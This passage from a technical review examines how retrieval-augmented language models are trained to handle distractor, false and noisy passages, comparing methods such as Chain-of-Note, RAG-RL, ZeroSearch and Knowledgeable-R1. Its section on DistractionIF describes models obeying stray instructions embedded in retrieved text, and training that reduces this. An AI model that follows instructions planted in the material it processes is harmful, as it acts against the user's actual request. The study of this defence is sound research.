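The control was a second Llama-2-7B trained on the same questions and passages to produce only the answer. To vary the noise, Yu and colleagues took questions for which the search system had found a gold passage and filled each prompt with set proportions of gold passages and other results for the same question. The table shows EM averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

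| Noisy passages in the prompt | Answer only | Notes, then answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.93 | 67.65 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 62.96 | 65.74 | 2.78 |
| 40% | 61.19 | 63.26 | 2.07 |
| 60% | 58.96 | 61.16 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 54.52 | 57.70 | 3.18 |
| 100% | 39.72 | 47.66 | 7.94 |

The notes added two or three points whenever the prompt contained a gold passage, even if it contained no noise. This part of the gain is a general improvement in reading. The notes helped much more only when every passage was noisy. Going from no noise to all noise lowered the control's score by 25 points and the note-writing model's by 20, so the notes reduced the drop by about a fifth.

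Yu and colleagues write that the note-writing model did nearly as well on pure noise as a model trained without retrieval. Their tables aren't enough to confirm this. The model without retrieval averaged about 40 EM on the full test sets, while the noise test used only questions for which search had succeeded, which are probably easier.

They tested refusals on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about the news, using questions from after May 2023 that Llama-2 had not seen in training. The share of questions refused rose from 6.1% to 15.0%, and EM fell from 15.6 to 13.7. (The text of the paper gives the rise as 10.5 points, but the table shows 8.9.)

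Wrong answers, measured by exact match, fell from 78.3% to 71.3% of the total. Under the earlier scoring, in which a wrong answer loses *k* points, the notes change the score by 7.0*k* − 1.9 points per 100 questions, so they raise it when *k* is above about 0.27. Most users would probably accept that trade, since a confident falsehood usually does more than a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

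### Do the notes drive the answer?

The notes change what the loss rewards. Let *N* be the total length of the notes in tokens, and *x* the question with its passages. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N+|y|}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(n_t \mid x, n_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x, n, y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the notes take 200 tokens and the answer takes 3, the answer makes up 1.5% of the tokens in the loss, so the model is trained almost entirely to predict the notes. It can't predict a note about Gerhardt and Cooper Barrett without reading the biography. Ignoring every passage therefore raises the loss, even if the model already knows who plays Jason.

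However, nothing in the loss makes the answer depend on the notes. A model could settle on "Steve Burton" as soon as it reads the question, write accurate notes and then give the answer it already had. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and reports evidence of it in a Cohere system that writes an answer first and adds citations afterwards. *CUE-R* (2026) makes the related point that changing the evidence can change the written reasoning while the answer stays just as correct.

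Writing notes raised the average time per answer from 0.61 to 12.0 seconds. To save time, Yu and colleagues tried hybrid training, which spends half the training time on notes followed by answers and half on answers alone, with a different prompt word for each. At test time they used only the prompt for direct answers. The hybrid model took 0.61 seconds per answer. It was slightly less accurate than the note-writing model but more accurate than the control at every noise level.

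Most of the benefit therefore remained without any notes at test time. The notes seem to help mainly as extra training that changes how the model reads, and less as a step it needs to reach the answer. Some of the benefit from this training may have little to do with relevance, because the control was not trained on GPT-4's notes and so learned less from the stronger model.

Notes may also help simply because they are a form of reasoning. Yu and colleagues did not train a Llama model on any other kind of written reasoning, but they compared prompts for GPT-4. Its average accuracy was 63.1% with a plain prompt, 64.4% when told to reason step by step and 65.7% when told to take notes, so step-by-step reasoning gave about half the gain that notes did.

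Shen and colleagues argue that a separate relevance judgement can be unnecessary, since their models learned to handle gold passages and distractors from final answers alone. The hybrid result partly supports them, because a model can do without a written judgement at test time. But the hybrid model was still trained on notes, and it did better than a model trained only on answers. Notes may also be more useful when a prompt mixes good and bad passages and the model has to decide which to use.

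### Rationales without a stronger teacher

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) gave Llama-3-8B a question, its search results and the true answer, and asked it to identify the useful documents and explain how they lead to the answer. They then fine-tuned the same model to write these explanations, or rationales, without seeing the answer. RAFT trains on similar explanations that quote the documents, but GPT-4 wrote them.

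The noise came from the search itself. On PopQA, for example, none of the retrieved documents contained the answer for about 31% of questions. The table compares four versions of Llama-3-8B, all given retrieved documents at test time. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer. The last dataset, ASQA, has ambiguous questions with several valid answers.

| Training | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMQA | ASQA |
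|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| RetRobust | 56.5 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| Rationales | **66.2** | **78.5** | **65.7** | **57.2** | **47.6** |

Training on rationales gave the best score on all five datasets. Its large lead over RetRobust is only weak evidence for rationales in particular, since RetRobust also scored lower than ordinary training on answers on every dataset.

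The scoring rule favours long responses, which have more chances to include the reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the Natural Questions responses instead, the lead over training on answers shrank from 9.1 points to 4.6. About half of the lead on that dataset may therefore come from the scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues also trained on rationales that the model had written without seeing any documents. These rationales can't teach the model to assess passages, because it had none to assess when it wrote them. Yet the trained model scored 64.5 on PopQA and 45.2 on ASQA, keeping about two thirds of the gain over answer-only training on PopQA and a third on ASQA. Much of the benefit on PopQA must therefore come from something other than learning to assess passages, such as practice in recalling related facts or longer responses.

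Training on crude assessments of the documents can hurt performance. When a program wrote the rationales from a template, marking a document as relevant if it contained the answer string, the trained model scored 59.6 on PopQA, below the model trained on answers alone. This is the labelling problem described earlier, and here the training target itself includes the wrong label.

Some evidence also suggests that the rationales help with noise. As Wei and colleagues added search results to the prompt, the share that was relevant fell. The model trained on rationales kept improving, while the gains of the model trained on answers shrank or reversed.

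### Reinforcement learning on prompts with distractors

Supervised training needs a written assessment for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons about the passages, extracts the useful parts and then answers, using its own knowledge if none of the passages help.

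Several studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward r_i becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer from that prompt.

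This gives distractors a specific use. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model answers correctly with probability *p*. The chance that a group is useless is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With seven responses and only a gold passage in the prompt, *p* might be 0.95, and about 70% of groups would be useless. A distractor that lowers *p* to 0.5 reduces this to under 2%, but one that lowers *p* to 0.05 brings it back to 70%. The best distractor for this kind of training therefore misleads the model about half the time, whereas RAAT selects the most damaging one available.

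Neither the ordinary loss nor a reward for the final answer can show where the answer came from. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reward for finding the useful information. The model copies or paraphrases that information into a marked section of its reasoning, and a second model checks that section against a reference. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) similarly rewards notes that support the final answer.

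*Lost in the Noise* took its training data from a general collection of instructions and added random documents, irrelevant chat histories and hard distractors written by a language model. It compared supervised fine-tuning with the two kinds of reward on three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives the average score on three retrieval datasets with hard distractors, calculated from the published results.

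| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for the answer | 27.4 | **36.1** | 51.4 |
| Reward for the answer and the information | **29.7** | 32.7 | **53.2** |

Fine-tuning on noisy prompts lowered all three scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting abilities they already had. This differs from most earlier results, but those came from older models trained and tested on the same kind of short factual question. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that developers should be careful about fine-tuning a reasoning model on noisy data.

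The extra reward raised the two Qwen models' scores by about two points and lowered the Llama model's by three. Over all eleven datasets, which also cover mathematics, tool use and social bias, it gave the best average for every model. Lee and colleagues also found that it reduced the share of responses in which a distractor misled the model's reasoning. They did not report results for the same reward-based training without distractors, so part of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself.

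### Rewarding citations

RAG-RL rewards the model for citing the right passages as well as for answering correctly. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) first described it in *RAG-RL* and later published it as *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning* (2026). Leaving aside a smaller term for correct formatting, the reward is

$$R = 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 5\cdot\text{recall} - 2\cdot c_{\text{wrong}}$$

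where recall is the share of gold passages that the model cites and c_wrong is the number of distractors it cites.

The question about the Oberoi family's hotel company has two gold passages. A model that answers "Delhi" and cites both receives a reward of 10. If it also cites the passage about the hotel complex in Jakarta, it receives 8, and if it answers from memory and cites nothing, it receives 5. Ignoring every passage therefore lowers the reward even when the model knows the answer. A model could still answer from memory and look for citations afterwards, but it would have to learn which passages are relevant.

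Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 questions from each of three datasets that require several facts per answer. They varied only the number of distractors, and every prompt included all the gold passages. In the first version, every prompt had the maximum number of distractors, which was 10 or 20 depending on the dataset. In the second, the number rose evenly from one to the maximum. In the third, half the prompts had the fewest distractors and half had the most. The table gives answer F1, first with distractors in the test prompt and then with gold passages only.

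| Training prompts | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 / 67.9 | 25.9 / 41.2 | 48.7 / 70.3 |
| All with the most distractors | 66.0 / 74.3 | 40.9 / 54.6 | 68.0 / 71.8 |
| Rising evenly | 68.7 / 75.7 | 44.7 / 61.1 | 68.9 / 74.3 |
| Half fewest, half most | **68.9 / 76.2** | **47.2 / 65.1** | **70.8 / 75.1** |

Training with fewer distractors gave better results even when the test prompts contained many. On MuSiQue, replacing half of the hardest training prompts with easy ones raised F1 by 6.3 points on test prompts with distractors and by 10.4 points on those without. The easy prompts mainly improved the model's use of gold passages, and the gap between the two test conditions widened. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model learns citation faster when it doesn't have to search through many passages first.

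Some of the improvement over the untrained model has little to do with distractors. When Huang and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting, a combined score for answers and citations on MuSiQue rose from 25.6 to 41.8. The full reward, which also covers correct answers and citations, raised it to 54.5, so the formatting reward alone produced more than half of the gain.

Like RAAT, RAG-RL never requires the model to recognise that search has failed. Huang and colleagues suggest also training the model to answer "unanswerable" when the passages are insufficient.

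### How much noise, and when

A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones. In RAG-RL, the mixture of easy and hard prompts mattered, but their order made almost no difference. With the evenly rising set on MuSiQue, the combined score was 51.1 whether the prompts ran from easy to hard or in random order.

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion for models that write their own search queries. Training such a model with a real search engine is expensive, and the developer can't control how good the results are. ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a language model that writes five short documents for each query. This simulator's prompt includes the question and its true answer, and changing one word in the prompt from "useful" to "noisy" makes the simulator write documents without the answer.

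For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the useful documents name Tom Dumoulin, while the noisy ones discuss the prize money for second place and the runners-up in other races. The noisy documents are hard distractors that look like ordinary search results because the researchers fine-tuned the simulator on real search results.

The probability of noisy results at step *i* of *m* is

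$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}(p_e - p_s)$$

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities and *b* is 4. Noise rises slowly at first and faster later. For Qwen2.5-7B, which goes from 0 to 0.75, it is 0.25 halfway through training. The model's only reward is the F1 of its final answer.

Sun and colleagues compared the rising schedule with a fixed noise probability of 0.5. The table shows average EM on seven datasets. Every model was given Google search results at test time.

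| Search during training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.81 | 34.21 |
| Simulated, noise fixed at 0.5 | 32.59 | 34.84 |
| Simulated, rising noise | **34.47** | **36.07** |

They credit the easy-to-hard order for the difference, but the two schedules also contain different amounts of noise. The fixed schedule adds noise to 50% of searches throughout training. The easy-to-hard schedule raises the share from 0 to 25% for the Qwen model and from 25% to 50% for Llama, which by the formula averages about 10% and 35% over training. Both models did better with the easy-to-hard schedule, so the order, the smaller amount of noise, or both could explain the result. A fixed schedule with the same average noise would separate the two effects.

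Sun and colleagues did not report a run with no noise, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy results help. They did find that simulated search can replace a real search engine at lower cost. About 64,000 searches cost $587 with Google and $71 with the largest simulator.

### Search agents that have to deal with distractors

*RAGShaper* does include a version trained without deliberate distractors. It uses supervised training instead of rewards, but the examples are whole searches, in which a teacher model reasons, sends a query, reads the results and decides what to do next. A language model first writes four kinds of distractor:

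- a document on the right topic but for the wrong year or version
- a false shortcut, which links two facts directly and skips the step between them
- a fragment that contains only part of the answer
- an opinion that contradicts the facts

The search tool then adds some of these distractors to the teacher's results, and the teacher isn't told about them. The results of the first search include two. Distractors never appear in two searches in a row, but otherwise each later search includes them with probability 0.5, so they appear in about one search in three. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer, so the student model learns from a teacher that met distractors and usually recovered.

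As reported earlier, removing the distractors from RAGShaper's data lowered the student's average EM from 48.8 to 33.8. This drop is harder to interpret because the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model scored 42.3 when trained on an equal number of examples from two human-written datasets. Those examples had no specially made distractors either, yet the model scored 8.5 points higher than it did with RAGShaper's data without distractors.

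The version without distractors was therefore unusually poor training data, so distractors alone can't account for the full 15 points. Removing them probably also made the tasks simpler and the searches shorter. The 6.5-point lead over the human-written data is a more cautious estimate of what the method adds, but it also includes the effect of longer and more varied searches.

The examples also give the student a lot of practice in searching again after a bad result, but very little in falling back on its own knowledge, which is the ability that RetRobust trains. The teacher never answered without searching, and it reached the right answer after failing to find anything useful in just 4.2% of the examples.

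### Instructions inside the passage

Some retrieved text misleads a model because it contains stray instructions, such as an editor's comment ("revise this paragraph") or a leftover setting ("Output as JSON"). Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of such cases, DistractionIF, in *The Curse of Helpfulness*. The user asks the model to translate, edit or otherwise process a text that contains three stray instructions. The model passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and follows none of the three.

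Larger models often did worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the cases, while the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. The larger models more often treated a stray comment as a request.

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 examples. The reward was the fraction of five conditions that a response met, so resisting two of the three instructions earned more than resisting none. All the training examples put the user's request and the text in one message, but the pass rate also rose in two other formats.

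| Where the user's request appears | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the text | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| In a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| In the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly, so the model had not become less willing to follow instructions from users.

Learning to ignore passages in general can't explain this improvement, because the model has to translate or edit the text and would fail if it gave the text less weight. It has to ignore selectively, using the text without following any instructions in it. This is easier than choosing between true and false passages, because the same rule applies in every case, whereas no such rule can determine whether Steve Burton or Billy Miller plays Jason.

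The recovery was also partial. Su and colleagues divided the perplexity of a response that obeys the stray instructions by that of a response that ignores them, so a higher ratio means the model assigns relatively less probability to obeying. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.45 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and training raised the larger model's ratio only to 1.51.

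## Do trained models ignore bad passages or all passages?

Most of the experiments described so far rule out a model that ignores passages completely, but few would detect one that ignores passages only when it has already learned an answer during training.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two trained models, A and B, give the same responses to 100 questions when they have no retrieved passages. Each answers 60 correctly, gives no answer to 20, and confidently gives a wrong or outdated answer to the other 20. Model A follows any passage that answers the question, while Model B follows one only when it has no answer of its own. Neither copies from distractors. The table shows how many questions each answers correctly.

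| Passage | Memory | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Distractor | Missing or wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| True | Missing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| True | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The models give different answers only when a true passage corrects what they memorized. If asked in 2015 who played Jason, and given a passage reporting that Billy Miller had taken over the role, model A would answer "Billy Miller", while model B would still answer "Steve Burton".

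A and B score the same in an experiment that uses only distractors and true passages about facts the models can already recall. Their average scores over all the true passages are 100 and 80, but the gap is this wide only because the example has so many confident errors. With four such errors in 100 questions, the gap would be four points, and a reader might attribute it to chance or weaker reading comprehension.

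If each of the 60 known questions comes with one false passage and no sign that it is false, A gets none right and B gets all 60. B would look far more robust in an experiment that scores answers against the truth, even though B, unlike A, can't use a correct passage to update its answers.

### What the test has to include

A test of selective ignoring therefore needs four kinds of case:

- true passages about facts the model does not know
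- true passages about facts the model has wrong
- distractors for facts it knows
- false passages for facts it knows, some with a usable warning sign (such as an old date) and some without

A model that ignores only bad passages follows the true ones, including the corrections, and rejects false passages more often when they carry a warning sign. A model that ignores passages in general also rejects many of the corrections, and it rejects false passages at about the same rate with or without the sign.

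True passages that correct the model's mistakes are the most useful cases, because researchers agree that a model should follow a true passage but disagree about whether it should follow a counterfactual one. Genuine corrections also have no traces of editing for the model to detect. It is hard to find enough of them, but experimenters can use facts that changed after the model's training data ended, or questions that the model repeatedly answers in the same wrong way.

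The experimenter should run the test before and after training, and also on a control model trained on the same questions without the bad passages. Suppose a model follows 70% of corrections before training, 60% after fine-tuning without bad passages and 45% after fine-tuning with them. Fine-tuning itself accounts for 10 points of the drop and the bad passages for the other 15. Without the control, the experimenter would attribute all 25 points to the bad passages.

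*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorts questions by what the model knows, which can also distort the results. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without passages, adding noisy search results lowered EM by 51.2 points, and adding results from an ideal search lowered it by 41.6. The second drop is surprising because a good passage should agree with a correct memory. For the models below 7 billion parameters, the difference between noisy and ideal results was not statistically significant, which suggests that adding any text caused much of the drop.

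Some of these losses may come from how the questions were chosen. If a group of questions starts with a perfect score, any change to the prompt can only lower it. EM also counts a reworded answer as wrong. Testing a harmless change, such as adding neutral text of the same length, would show how much of the loss is unrelated to the passage's content.

The split still matters for a developer because the average combines a modest gain on unknown facts with a very large loss on known ones. The 7-billion-parameter model could answer only 18.5% of the questions from memory. Noisy results raised EM by 8.0 points on the rest, but overall EM fell by about 3 points.

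### When ignoring every passage is the best policy

For some training mixtures, general ignoring is the most accurate policy available. Suppose that a passage suggests the right answer with probability *r*, that memory is right with probability *m*, that their errors are independent and that nothing marks a bad passage. When the two disagree, they can't both be right, and if both are wrong the choice makes no difference. The cases that matter have the probabilities

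$$P(\text{only the passage is right}) = r(1-m)$$

$$P(\text{only memory is right}) = m(1-r)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives *r* − *m*, so the model should follow the passage in a conflict only when *r* exceeds *m*. The table shows the results for a model whose memory is right 80% of the time.

| | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the passage is right | 18% | 10% |
| Only memory is right | 8% | 40% |
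| Accuracy if the model always follows the passage | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy if the model always uses memory | 80% | 80% |

The model should follow every passage when search results are good and ignore every passage, including the half that are right, when they are poor. The copying-rate formula from the discussion of target answers has the same threshold. Its share of unsupported answers, *n*, corresponds to 1 − *r*, so the best copying rate reaches zero when *r* falls to *m*. The threshold does not depend on the errors being independent, because cases in which both sources are right or both are wrong cancel out. Independence affects only how common each kind of conflict is.

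Signs of quality can change the result. Suppose *r* is 0.5 because half the passages come from a recognisably good source that is right 90% of the time, and the rest from one that is right 10% of the time. A model that follows the good source and otherwise uses memory scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 85%, which beats the 80% it would get by ignoring every passage. If the two sources were right 70% and 30% of the time, both would be less reliable than memory, and the model should ignore them both. A sign of quality is useful only if it picks out some passages that are more reliable than memory when *r* is below *m*, or some that are less reliable when *r* is above *m*.

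The model's confidence can also help it choose between memory and the passage. An average *m* of 0.8 over 100 questions might come from 75 on which memory is right 95% of the time and 25 on which it is right 35% of the time. If *r* is 0.5, the best policy is to use memory for the 75 and the passage for the 25, which gives about 84% accuracy. Model B follows this policy, which beats the 80% from memory alone and doesn't require judging any passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier research in which models favored memory for facts they were confident about and the prompt for new ones.

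Anything that raises *m* on the training questions therefore strengthens the incentive to ignore all passages. RetRobust raises *m* by keeping only questions that GPT-3 could answer, and RAFT raises it by making the model memorise answers.

### Worse search results in training

Longpre and colleagues found the effect that this reasoning predicts. They measured it with the memorisation ratio, which compares how often a model gives its original answer and how often it gives the substitute after a program has swapped the answer in a gold passage:

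$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 60% and something else 20%, the ratio is 25%. The ratio includes only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

As reported earlier, training T5 on passages from lower in the search ranking raised the ratio, with both a neural search system and one that matches words. Training on gold passages lowered the ratio.

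When the model overrode a passage in this experiment, it mostly did so with an answer it had learned during fine-tuning. The ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers also appeared among the training answers, but only 1.5% for the others. For answers seen in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The largest models also showed some increase for unseen answers.

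The models were at least somewhat selective about which passages they ignored. When the program made a passage nonsensical by replacing a number or date with a name, they gave their original answer at least 83% of the time for familiar answers. But spotting that kind of error is much easier than telling Steve Burton from Billy Miller.

Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training set, equal in number to a quarter of the original examples, with the substitute answer as the target. The ratio for familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. EM on unaltered passages with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0, which suggests that relying on memory had led the model to wrong answers even when the passage was true. The extra training examples may also have helped. The tests used only gold passages and altered gold passages, so the experiment can't show whether poor search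 results in training had made the model better at ignoring distractors.

### Reliance can fall without deliberate noise

A control is necessary because ordinary training can also reduce a model's reliance on passages. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on a broad collection of requests and responses. They used prompts that contradicted well-known facts or sayings and recorded how often the output contained the answer the prompt called for. For Llama-2-7B tuned on the TULU dataset, this rate rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard tests, including SQuAD, kept rising long after the fall began.

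They tested several simple explanations, mostly with Llama-2-7B and another instruction dataset, Alpaca. Removing the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals did not stop the model from returning to its memorised capitals. Reliance on the context also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the data, and even when they fine-tuned on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

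Their explanation is that the model doesn't need the context for many training examples. If a passage says that somebody called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model can learn this only from the passage, but it may have already learned the same fact about Einstein.

An invented example shows how this could produce a rise and then a fall. Each training example pushes the model by an amount roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the right answer. Suppose this probability starts at 0.05 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.4, so the Emmy example dominates and the model learns to read the passage. When the probabilities reach 0.98 and 0.85, the pushes are 0.02 and 0.15, so the Einstein example dominates and the model can lower its loss further by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a single-layer transformer, under simplifying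 assumptions.

Their most successful remedy was to drop the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context. Reliance on the context then barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD, but standard test scores were lower than after training on all of Alpaca.

RetRobust's GPT-3 filter works in the opposite direction, because it probably favours questions like the Einstein example. Distractors may also push the model towards memory. In their simplified model, Goyal and colleagues show that adding questions with no context shifts attention further towards memory. Unless the model learns to recognise distractors and treat them differently, a distractor paired with the true answer is similar to having no context, because the model has to answer from memory in both cases.

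They also tried adding counterfactual passages, with less success than Longpre and colleagues. When these passages made up 10% of the Alpaca data, the model relied more on the context when tested on altered biographies, which resembled the added passages, but not when asked to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that set attention helped on one of three tests.

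Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of information in the prompt. In the 2024 preprint, they report that examples depending on this information are rare in all three of their training datasets. They added a marker to the prompts of those examples, and the trained models then paid more attention to the context whenever the marker was present. The marker gives developers some control over how much a model relies on context, but someone still has to decide when to use it.

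In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained with a context attended to it more closely, and relied less on memory, than models trained without one. This is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' results, since training with passages can make a model rely more on its context overall even if part of that gain is lost as training continues.

### Signs inside the model

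Attention measurements may not settle whether a trained model ignores only bad passages or all passages. Selective ignoring should reduce attention to distractors but not to gold passages, while general ignoring should reduce both. Goyal and colleagues found that average attention to the context rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca. They draw no causal conclusion from this, because information from the context spreads to other tokens in a deep network, and the model can also get it by attending to those tokens.

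Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to selective ignoring. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, x_iᵀWx_j, and fine-tuning adds x_iᵀΔWx_j to it. To remove noise, the addition has to be strongly negative for irrelevant tokens. To keep the attention weights of the relevant tokens within a fraction ε of their ideal values, the additions for those tokens have to be almost equal:

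$$\max_{j}\,(x_i^{\top}\Delta W x_j) - \min_{k}\,(x_i^{\top}\Delta W x_k) \lesssim \ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

where *j* and *k* range over the relevant tokens. If ε is 0.05, the additions may differ by only about 0.05. A single matrix ΔW has to meet both demands.

Their remedy passes the addition through a curve that is steep near zero and then flattens:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \max(\xi\tanh x,\ x) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\ x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

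With ξ at 5, additions of 1 and −1 become about 3.8 and −3.8, which separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Additions of 2 and 3 become about 4.8 and 5.0, so two relevant tokens stay close together. Liu and colleagues also note that passages usually come before the question in the prompt, so a model that reads from left to right processes each passage without access to the question. They suggest putting the question first.

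The theorem describes how hard it is to remove the noise while preserving the original attention pattern, but a model could still read well with a different pattern. Liu and colleagues reply that filtering and reasoning would then compete for the same limited capacity. But this conflict can't be severe on simple questions, because Shen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning improved scores on distractors with little loss on gold passages.

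*Controllable Context Sensitivity* (2024) suggests another possible test. Models fine-tuned to answer from the prompt or from memory, as instructed, did so with 85% to 95% accuracy. A single direction in the internal state of one layer encodes which source the model follows. Moving the state along this direction also changed the behaviour of related models that had not been fine-tuned this way.

Noise training could make a model ignore all passages by shifting its internal representation of every prompt in a direction that favours memory over the passage. If the model had instead learned to ignore only distractors, the shift should be large for prompts with distractors and small for prompts with gold passages. Researchers could measure the shift for each kind of prompt by comparing the model's representations before and after training.

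### Rewarding the better of two answers

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tries to directly train a model to choose between the passage and its memory. The method, Knowledgeable-R1, has the model write some answers with the passage in the prompt and some without it. It then places the answers written without the passage after the prompt that contains it, and pools both sets to compare their rewards.

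Suppose the passage falsely names Billy Miller, so four answers based on it are wrong, while four closed-book answers are right. Under ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from the four wrong answers alone. In the combined pool, the average reward is 0.5, so the closed-book answers get an advantage of +1 and the passage-based answers get −1. If the passage were right and the model's memory wrong, the signs would flip. The same rule can teach the model to follow good passages and resist bad ones, provided it can tell them apart.

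The method also deliberately favours memory. It multiplies the negative advantages of closed-book answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1, to keep memory available as a fallback when most training passages are helpful. At a factor of 0.2, a wrong closed-book answer gets an advantage of −0.2 instead of −1. This might encourage the model to ignore some good passages as well as bad ones.

On one set of questions with misleading passages, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 37.3% correctly, compared with 19.7% for ordinary GRPO. The original model scored 8.1% with the passages and 25.8% without them. The trained model beat the original's closed-book score, so it must have done more than ignore the passages and give the original's closed-book answers. It may have become better at answering from memory, because part of the training rewards correct closed-book answers. The paper also reports no loss when the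 retrieved text is fully accurate. This is evidence that the model doesn't ignore all passages, and it is strongest for questions where the accurate text corrects the model, because the model can't answer those from memory.

### What the main experiments tested

The table compares the main experiments on RetRobust, RAFT, RAAT and Chain-of-Note, and those of Shen and colleagues, with the test described above.

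| Experiment | True passages | Distractors without a gold passage | Deliberately false passages | Facts the model lacks, scored separately | Comparison trained without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust | Top search results, unchecked | Yes | No | No | Yes, on top search results |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, on gold passages |
| RAFT | Yes, among distractors | Not separately | No | No | In one experiment |
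| RAAT | Yes | No | Only beside a gold passage | No | Yes, on gold passages |
| Chain-of-Note | Yes | Yes | No | Only recent news | No |

None of them separately scored true passages that contradict the model's memory, so none can distinguish model A from model B.

The earlier results for RetRobust and RAAT at least show that those models don't ignore all retrieved passages. Chain-of-Note's news questions come closest to testing only facts the model doesn't already know, but Yu and colleagues used them mainly to test refusals, and they trained their control model on the same noisy passages.

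Zhou and colleagues' experiment with refusals gives the clearest sign that a trained model can ignore passages in general. They trained that model only on irrelevant passages, so the finding is weak evidence about models trained on RetRobust's mixture.

### Why two studies of noisy training seem to disagree

Shen and colleagues found little change on gold passages even when half the training examples had distractors. Li and colleagues found that similar examples lead a model to neglect its passages. They define context noise as training examples where the passage does not imply the target answer, or where the model has to ignore a passage that does imply the answer. Shen and colleagues' distractor examples fit this definition, because the target is always the true answer, even when the passage is a distractor.

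The two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues used false passages about facts that all five of their original models had already learned, so following the passage meant overriding a strong memory. Shen and colleagues averaged over gold passages, whether or not the model had learned the fact. Model B would therefore do badly on Li and colleagues' test but could do well on Shen and colleagues'.

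A model can score normally on ordinary passages and still often ignore passages that contradict its memory, as Li and colleagues' noisily trained model did.

Shen and colleagues' results still rule out the possibility that the trained model largely ignored all passages. After training with 50% distractors, gold passages must have supplied about 29 of the 54 points that the model could not get from memory on AmbigQA, even if every answer it remembered stayed right. After training on gold passages alone, the figure was 30.

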